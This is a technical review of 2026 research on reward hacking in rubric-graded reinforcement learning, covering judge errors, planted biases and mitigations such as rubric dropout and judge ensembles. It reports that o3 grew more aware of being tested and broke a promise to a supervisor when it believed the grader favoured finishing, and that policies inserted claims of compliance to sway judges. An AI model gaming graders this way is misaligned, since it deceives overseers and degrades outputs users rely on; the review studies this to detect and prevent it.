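Liu and colleagues' policies answered without reasoning first and needed hundreds of steps of trial and error to find their best exploits. A policy that reasons before answering can also reason about how it will be graded. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. It examined a part of the o3 model's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

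As training went on, o3 reasoned more often about rewards, grading and oversight that the task did not mention, both in difficult engineering tasks and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test where the model can falsify safety records, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly the same. The rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed in training remained very low, so this reasoning can increase before a developer sees any exploits.

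A model that reasons about its grader doesn't necessarily act on the grader's preferences. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. They made two copies of the model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

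In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't complete its programming task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, on falsifying records, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leaders, while choices between the other parties changed much less. This makes it less likely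 that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one coding test, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training that rewards cheating may therefore teach a general tendency to follow the grader as well as specific tricks.

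Visible reasoning did not reliably reveal these changes. On a separate set of tests, the early and late versions of o3 both mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts. Yet in the promise test, the late version's behaviour depended much more on the grader. A developer who only searches a policy's reasoning for such remarks could miss the change.

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the grader in their documents checked code automatically. Nobody has yet used this method on a policy trained with rubrics and a language-model judge. If such a policy has a similar tendency, it could work out what the judge will credit instead of discovering it by chance, and might find exploits in fewer steps than Liu and colleagues' policies did.

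## Scale AI's study of reward hacking with weak and strong judges

In Liu and colleagues' study, the reference judge and the training judge both wrongly gave high scores to the same refusals. In May 2026, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, three of whom had worked on Rubrics as Rewards, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The study uses three reference judges from different companies, which makes a shared mistake less likely. It measures hacking caused by a judge's errors separately from hacking caused by gaps in the rubric.

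### Two training judges and a panel of three

The researchers trained the main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four GRPO runs, one for each combination of judge (weak or strong) and subject (medical or scientific questions). The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts, each had about 26 criteria.

The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers never used its verdicts in the training reward. They chose the training judges by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses.

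| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel | False credits | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These error rates are shares of all criteria, including those the responses met. By the panel's count, the untrained policy earned about 25% of the available reward in medicine and 30% in science. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave credit for roughly 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science, compared with 6% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Another candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did worse than GPT-4o-mini, giving false credit on 37.1% of all medical criteria.

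The researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both, about the same as the panel's members, so when the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may be wrong. This check used responses from GPT-4 models and rubrics from another source, so it doesn't show how accurate the panel was on the trained policies' responses.

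Every judge read the whole rubric in one call. This made judges more lenient in Liao and colleagues' tests, but it seems to have mattered little here, since grading each medical criterion separately changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward usually mixes real improvement with false credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 training steps. Let $N_k^{(t)}=1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and let $J_k^{(t)}=1$ if all three panel members reject it at checkpoint $t$. With weights $w_k$, and summing over the criteria of all the test prompts, the exploitation rate is

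$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k^{(t)}J_k^{(t)}}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k^{(t)}}$$

The table gives an invented example for the patient with chest pain.

| Criterion | Weight | Credit at the previous checkpoint | Credit now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call emergency services | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Asks about breathlessness and sweating | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Explains why the patient should not drive | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
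| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The question about breathlessness and sweating is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. A majority vote would also reject the explanation about driving and raise the rate to 58%, so requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative. The credit for plain language is also false, but it doesn't count towards the rate because it is not new. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure, the overclaim fraction, which also counts old false credits.

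The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned points that are false, so it can rise even if the policy gains false points no faster than before. Suppose 39 of every 100 new points are false at first. If the false points stay at 39 while the genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. A high rate still means that most of the new reward isn't real progress, whatever the cause.

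### Rising rewards under the weak judge

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of the exploitation measured with GPT-OSS-120B may be errors by the panel, given how closely this stronger judge matched the experts.

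GPT-4o-mini's scores rose steeply in both domains. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Its score for the science policy rose only from 0.30 to 0.36 before levelling off.

The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

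Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the policies on HealthBench, which uses different prompts, criteria written by physicians, and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the policy reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain, but their figures give 19%. That policy still finished 6.3 points above its starting score, so training with the weak judge was useful overall, although the later stages were wasteful.

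Fan and Yoon saw a clearer decline when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs, the reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell, so using a newer small judge does not necessarily prevent reward hacking.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence about why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three main types.

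The most common type, at 36.0% of cases, is giving credit when a response meets only part of a compound criterion. For example, one criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to haemodilution (thinner blood). A response that makes the comparison but omits haemodilution should fail, but a judge that checks only the comparison will pass it.

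In 34.6% of cases, the judge treated something implied as if the response had stated it. Fan and Yoon give a real example. A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines vary from place to place, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

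The remaining 29.4% were overly loose matches. For the pregnancy criterion, a judge might accept the remark that blood volume rises and mild anaemia is common, which is on the right topic but makes a different claim.

The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than faults of one model. The method may have contributed to the similarity, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the content and describe only which structural requirement the judge had failed to enforce. An error caused by a confident tone would probably still have been classified as one of the same three types.

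Other researchers have found policies that influence the judge in this way. In early experiments at Meta for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) first trained one policy to imitate responses that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A policy that had started differently had only 1.7% of its responses flagged, and its score barely changed.

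### Detecting stalled progress without a judge

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges to grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's probabilities to compare how it writes with and without the rubric in its context.

At each checkpoint, the researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample $K=10$ responses to each test prompt. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response, once with the rubric in its instructions ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and once with the prompt alone ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). For a set $D$ of test prompts, the gap is

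$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{i,j}-\ell^{\text{cond}}_{i,j}\right]$$

where $i$ runs over the prompts and $j$ over the responses. The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more probable under the instructions that produced them. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is $e^{-0.3}=0.74$ times as probable without the rubric. A gap of zero would mean that the policy writes the same way whether or not it has the rubric.

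The responses written with the rubric are a demanding target. Before training, the panel gave the policy's responses in medicine 0.75 when it had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. In science the scores were 0.65 and 0.30. The policy could therefore already write much of what the rubrics required, and training had to teach it to do so without seeing them. The scores with the rubric stayed high throughout the weak-judge runs, so the gap between the two scores did not shrink merely because the responses written with the rubric got worse.

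Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Most measures that rise early and then level off would correlate strongly with one another, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even in the weak-judge runs, where the panel's score had already started to fall.

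Stopping training at the gap's peak had a modest practical benefit. Across the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

The gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because responses written to satisfy the rubric serve as its ideal. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, although a test without the rubric suggested the responses had worsened.

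### Higher rubric scores and worse responses

The panel's three models compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained policy on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged holistically, without the rubric.

The holistic judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench's prompts and found a much smaller decline.

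| Quality | Medical prompts, before training | After training | HealthBench, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training with the weak judge also produced worse results on this test. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. A better judge therefore helped even with the same rubric, but no trained policy beat its untrained version in the holistic comparisons.

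The researchers think this is because rubrics mostly reward a response for what it includes. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or forbid something, carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be wrong, padded or misleading.

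Training improved the policy's performance on what the rubric weights rewarded. The share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Some of the added material was probably useful, since about half of the rubrics' weight was for specific factual statements, which stock phrases can't satisfy.

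To see how these changes were related, the researchers compared responses to the same prompt from different stages of training. Responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). Errors therefore seem to have increased mainly because the policy made more claims.

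The HealthBench results fit this explanation. Presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, and responses grew by a factor of only 1.7. Holistic judges preferred the untrained policy in 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner, much closer to an even split. But the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, so HealthBench's better balance can't have changed what it learned. Testing whether balance is the cause would require training on a more balanced rubric.

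### How far to trust the holistic judges

The finding that responses got worse depends on the holistic judges, whose instructions discouraged long answers. A response with one or two incorrect claims gets 5 out of 7 for factual correctness, and one with three or four gets 3, however many claims it makes. An answer with two errors among 15 claims therefore scores higher on this measure than one with four errors among 30, although both have the same error rate. The judges were also instructed to prefer a short, fully accurate response to a long list with several mistakes. This preference is sensible for medical advice, but nobody asked patients or physicians which responses they would choose.

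Scale AI's three judges agreed on the direction of every change in quality, but they all had the same instructions, and other judges have disagreed sharply with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared Qwen3-4B before and after rubric training, with three training runs in each domain. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. The judges apparently differed on whether the trained model's more complete science answers justified their extra length. The preference for the original model in medicine therefore seems fairly solid, but in science it depends on the judge.

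*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives a different explanation for the medical decline, attributing it more to the weighted sum than to missing criteria. One experiment kept the training rubric's wording but grouped its criteria, so that a response earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group. This raised the trained model's score on the physicians' separate criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Instead adding one criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the score to 34.2. Making both changes and rewriting the groups raised it to 43.1, still below the untrained model's 54.1. These results support both explanations, although the added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the test.

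Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each condition, so they can't measure how much their results vary between runs. The large gap between the judges is unlikely to be due to chance, since Fan and Yoon found a similar divergence with other models. Small differences in timing or in the final HealthBench scores could be due to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about presence-based criteria as correlational, and suggest follow-up experiments that change the weights or add negative criteria.

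### Planting a known bias in the judge

A study from June 2026 approached the problem from the opposite direction. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that Mahmoud and colleagues "overlook the underlying drivers" of judges' weaknesses. An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. They therefore added a single known bias to the reward:

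$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were a particular word or phrase, a friendly closing, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions, which gave eight combinations of feature and dataset.

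Hacking occurred in six of the eight cases. The researchers dated its start to the step when the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. To explain the differences in timing, they used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful responses. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25.

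| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrase | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular word | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Hacking started earlier for features that already accompanied good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training initially reinforces such a feature along with the good responses, so it becomes common before the policy exploits the feature itself. This pattern comes from only six runs, and the size of the bonus also mattered. When they raised $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 for the phrase on HealthBench, hacking started at step 70 instead of step 133, although the odds ratio changed little. The two combinations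 without hacking were a friendly closing on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers believe these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy is more likely to exploit an error if it already produces the responses that trigger the error.

Once hacking started, its pace depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

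The biases hurt the policy's performance. Training with the ordinary judge raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise resulted in a score of 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking without access to the unbiased score or the bonus. It found where hacking started in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined a fixed sample of steps separately, missed three of the runs. Detection may be harder in ordinary training, where several biases can operate at once.

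The two studies agree that policies learn to exploit a judge's consistent errors, and that the training reward alone doesn't reveal this. Their accounts of the cause are compatible, since Mahmoud and colleagues classify the mistakes an ordinary judge makes about a criterion, while Wang and colleagues explain why a policy finds one weakness sooner than another. The criticism about overlooked drivers is partly fair, because a classification by logical form doesn't explain what led the judge to accept a response. But Wang and colleagues chose their biases in advance, so their experiment can't show which biases produced Scale AI's false credits.

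Scale AI's researchers also don't test the claim that a rubric can mislead a policy even when the judge applies it well. Their unbiased score comes from a judge with a rubric. To check it, two of them graded responses from 24 training steps under the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If those rubrics had left out concision or accuracy, both the researchers and the judge would have ignored that quality.

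## Four ways to train against an imperfect judge

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished reward hacking caused by a judge's errors from reward hacking caused by gaps in the rubric. Between August and November 2026, researchers published four methods for training a policy despite such faults. The methods change which verdicts count towards the reward, or how the verdicts are combined, without training a better judge.

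### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, notes that a rubric usually stays the same throughout training. Machine-written rubrics repeat generic criteria, such as "well-organized", across many prompts. If a policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, it can satisfy this criterion wherever it appears, and each further training step reinforces the habit.

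At every step, the method removes a random share of the criteria, typically 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. It calculates the weighted score from the criteria that remain. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, since GRPO couldn't compare them fairly otherwise. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Let $\ell_k$ be the number of points by which a response beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If the method drops each criterion with probability $f$, the response's total lead has a mean of $(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k$ and a variance of

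$$f(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k^2$$

Suppose a response leads by four points and $f=0.5$. The average lead after dropout is two points, however the response earned it. But the standard deviation is 2 if the whole lead came from one criterion, and 1 if it came from four criteria worth a point each. A response whose lead comes from one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than one that is better on many. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

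To measure hacking, they graded the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks whose prompts and criteria did not appear in training. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Under ordinary training on medical prompts, Qwen3-8B's score from the reference judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Its score from the training judge kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

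The growth of this gap is more informative than its size, which may only reflect that one judge is stricter. If the policy's true quality at step $t$ is $q_t$ and the two judges give scores of $q_t+a$ and $q_t+b$, the gap is $a-b$ at every step. A constant bias therefore can't widen the gap or make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that depends on the responses can. For example, a reference judge that penalises long answers would become harsher as answers grew. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but late responses from the ordinary run consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests real hacking.

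The table gives the reference judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

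Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria hidden, the 8B science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training. The peaks differed little, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout than the table suggests.

The medical gains may also be partly luck. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. The table reports the run that scored 26.2, and the other scored 23.1, no better than ordinary training. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

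Dropping criteria one at a time works poorly when several of them check the same thing. One rubric, about a common childhood elbow injury, has three criteria that all require the age after which the injury becomes rare. If each is dropped with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria in advance and drops each group as a unit, so all three disappear 50% of the time. Policies trained with it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained with ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical policy, compared with the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9 points.

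### Giving credit only when criteria hold together

Dropout leaves the weighted sum in place. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies that sum as the main reason its medical policy's score fell on physicians' consensus criteria. The researchers found the incentive for this before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
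|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase changed either reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, an answer could therefore lose its key advice, gain one medical term and score higher than before.

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding what the patient should do next. The language model rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause naming a fault that would fail the response at that stage, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the response earns the group's combined weight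 only if it meets every criterion and avoids the named fault.

In the chest-pain rubric from the beginning of this report, a response that omits the emergency call but meets the two lesser criteria scores 0.5. If the emergency call and the question about warning signs formed one group, that response would earn only the 0.3 points for plain language, or 0.15 after dividing by the total weight. The drawback is that a response containing only the emergency call would fall from 0.5 to 0.

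More generally, if a policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward in proportion to

$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{\sum_\ell \tilde w_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

where $I_k$ is the group that contains criterion $i$ and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's weight. With two other criteria in the group, the product is 0.04 if the policy meets each of them 20% of the time and 0.81 if it meets each 90% of the time. An isolated fragment earns almost nothing, and the last missing piece of a stage earns nearly the group's full weight.

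The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results.

| Training reward | Physicians' consensus criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
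| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric improved on the weighted sum by both measures. But asking the judge for one overall score, the option that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did equally well and required no grouping. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of the loss on the equivalent measure, while the overall score recovered at most 3.2. Shorter responses barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

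The ProRubric policy is still 17 points worse than the untrained model on the consensus criteria. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material raises the reward, and the policy's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Imitating a set of published responses to the same kind of prompt raised the consensus score to 66.3, above the untrained model. Imitation had other drawbacks, such as a 12-point drop on GPQA-Diamond for Qwen3-8B, but the higher consensus score shows that the training prompts didn't cause the decline.

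ProRubric needs one round of rewriting per prompt and no change to the training algorithm. The researchers did not measure how much compute its judging uses. Merging a rubric into too few groups removes training signal. With a single group, all rollouts received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, so the policy learned nothing from those sets.

### Combining two judges and dropping disputed rollouts

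Adding up verdicts better can't help if the verdicts depend on which model is the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, using the same rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' datasets each time. They then tested RaRE, a method that combines two judges.

In RaRE, each judge reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 5. As in the Meta and Yale experiments, the researchers use the judge's expected rating, $E$. They also calculate a confidence $c$ from the probability $p(k)$ that the judge assigns to each rating $k$:

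$$c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_k (k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

The reward is proportional to the confidence-weighted average of the judges' expected ratings. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's expected rating is 3, with a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

RaRE also excludes rollouts on which the judges disagree strongly. If their ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, the method replaces the rollout's reward with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group, which makes its advantage zero. In the example, the ratings of 4 and 3 differ by 25% of the scale, so the rollout stays. If the second judge had been certain of a 2, the difference would be 50% and the rollout would have no effect on the policy.

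| Training judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed rollouts dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed rollouts dropped | 36.4 |

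Training with the best single judge improved on the untrained model by about twice as much as training with the worst. The policies' scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. Part of the spread arose because some judges encouraged longer answers than others. In a separate test that cut responses off at about 1,000 tokens, 97% of the GPT-OSS-120B policy's responses reached the limit, and that policy scored below the untrained model.

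Plain averaging did not beat the better of the two judges, and only the full method clearly beat all five single judges. GPT-4o-mini both supplied some of the rewards and graded these results, but RaRE still ranked first when a judge from another company regraded the responses. On GPQA-Diamond, which has known answers, RaRE led the best single judge by 0.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

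The HealthBench lead is less secure than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4 with no rollouts dropped, 27.3 with 2% dropped, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. It's hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score by four points and dropping 5% would raise it by nearly two, so much of the difference is probably variation between runs. The researchers also chose the 30% threshold on those questions, which belong to the benchmark they used for the final comparison. Dropping disputed rollouts did not help every pair. With plain averages, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored only 29.5, below either judge alone.

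RaRE needs two judges for every rollout, and its confidence weights require the judges' probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The researchers also warn that if one judge correctly notices a dangerous recommendation and the other misses it, the method discards the rollout, so the policy never learns to avoid that recommendation.

### Asking the same judge five times

Two judges may disagree because they apply different standards, or because a judge's own verdicts vary when it grades the same response again. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the second cause by having one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, grade each response five times on every criterion. On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria received unstable verdicts during training.

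*RAR²* keeps a criterion if the differences between responses are large compared with the judge's inconsistency. It assumes that the judge passes response $g$ with some fixed probability $q_g$, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of passes in $K$ attempts then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. It has two parameters, the average pass rate $\mu$ and the correlation $\phi$ between two verdicts on the same response. If $\phi=0$, every response has the same chance of passing, and the verdicts are coin tosses as far as telling responses apart is concerned. If $\phi=1$, the judge always repeats itself. The share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from real differences between responses is

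$$\rho_K=\frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

With five verdicts, this share is at least one half when $\phi\ge1/6$. The method calculates the probability that $\phi\ge1/6$, given the verdicts, and drops the criterion if that probability is below 55%.

Suppose the judge grades four responses five times each on two criteria. The responses pass the first criterion 5, 5, 0 and 0 times, and the second 3, 2, 3 and 2 times. Both criteria have a pass rate of 50%. If every verdict were a fair coin toss, counts of 0 and 5 would each have probability 1/32, and counts of 2 and 3 would each have probability 10/32. If $\phi=1/3$, every count from 0 to 5 has probability 1/6. The first criterion's counts are therefore $(32/6)^4\approx809$ times as likely under $\phi=1/3$ as under coin tosses. The second criterion's counts are about 12 times as likely under coin tosses as under $\phi=1/3$.

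The full calculation covers every value of $\phi$ and starts by assuming that low values are more likely. If the pass rate is known to be 50%, the probability that $\phi\ge1/6$ is about 48% before any verdicts. The verdicts raise it to 99% for the first criterion and lower it to 16% for the second, so the method keeps only the first. With a single verdict per response, the second criterion might still have split the group into passes and failures, and GRPO would have treated the split as a real difference between the responses.

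The filter keeps a criterion when there is too little evidence to judge it, and it never drops one worth eight or more points, positive or negative. A vital criterion, such as an emergency referral, can therefore stay in the reward even if it is noisy.

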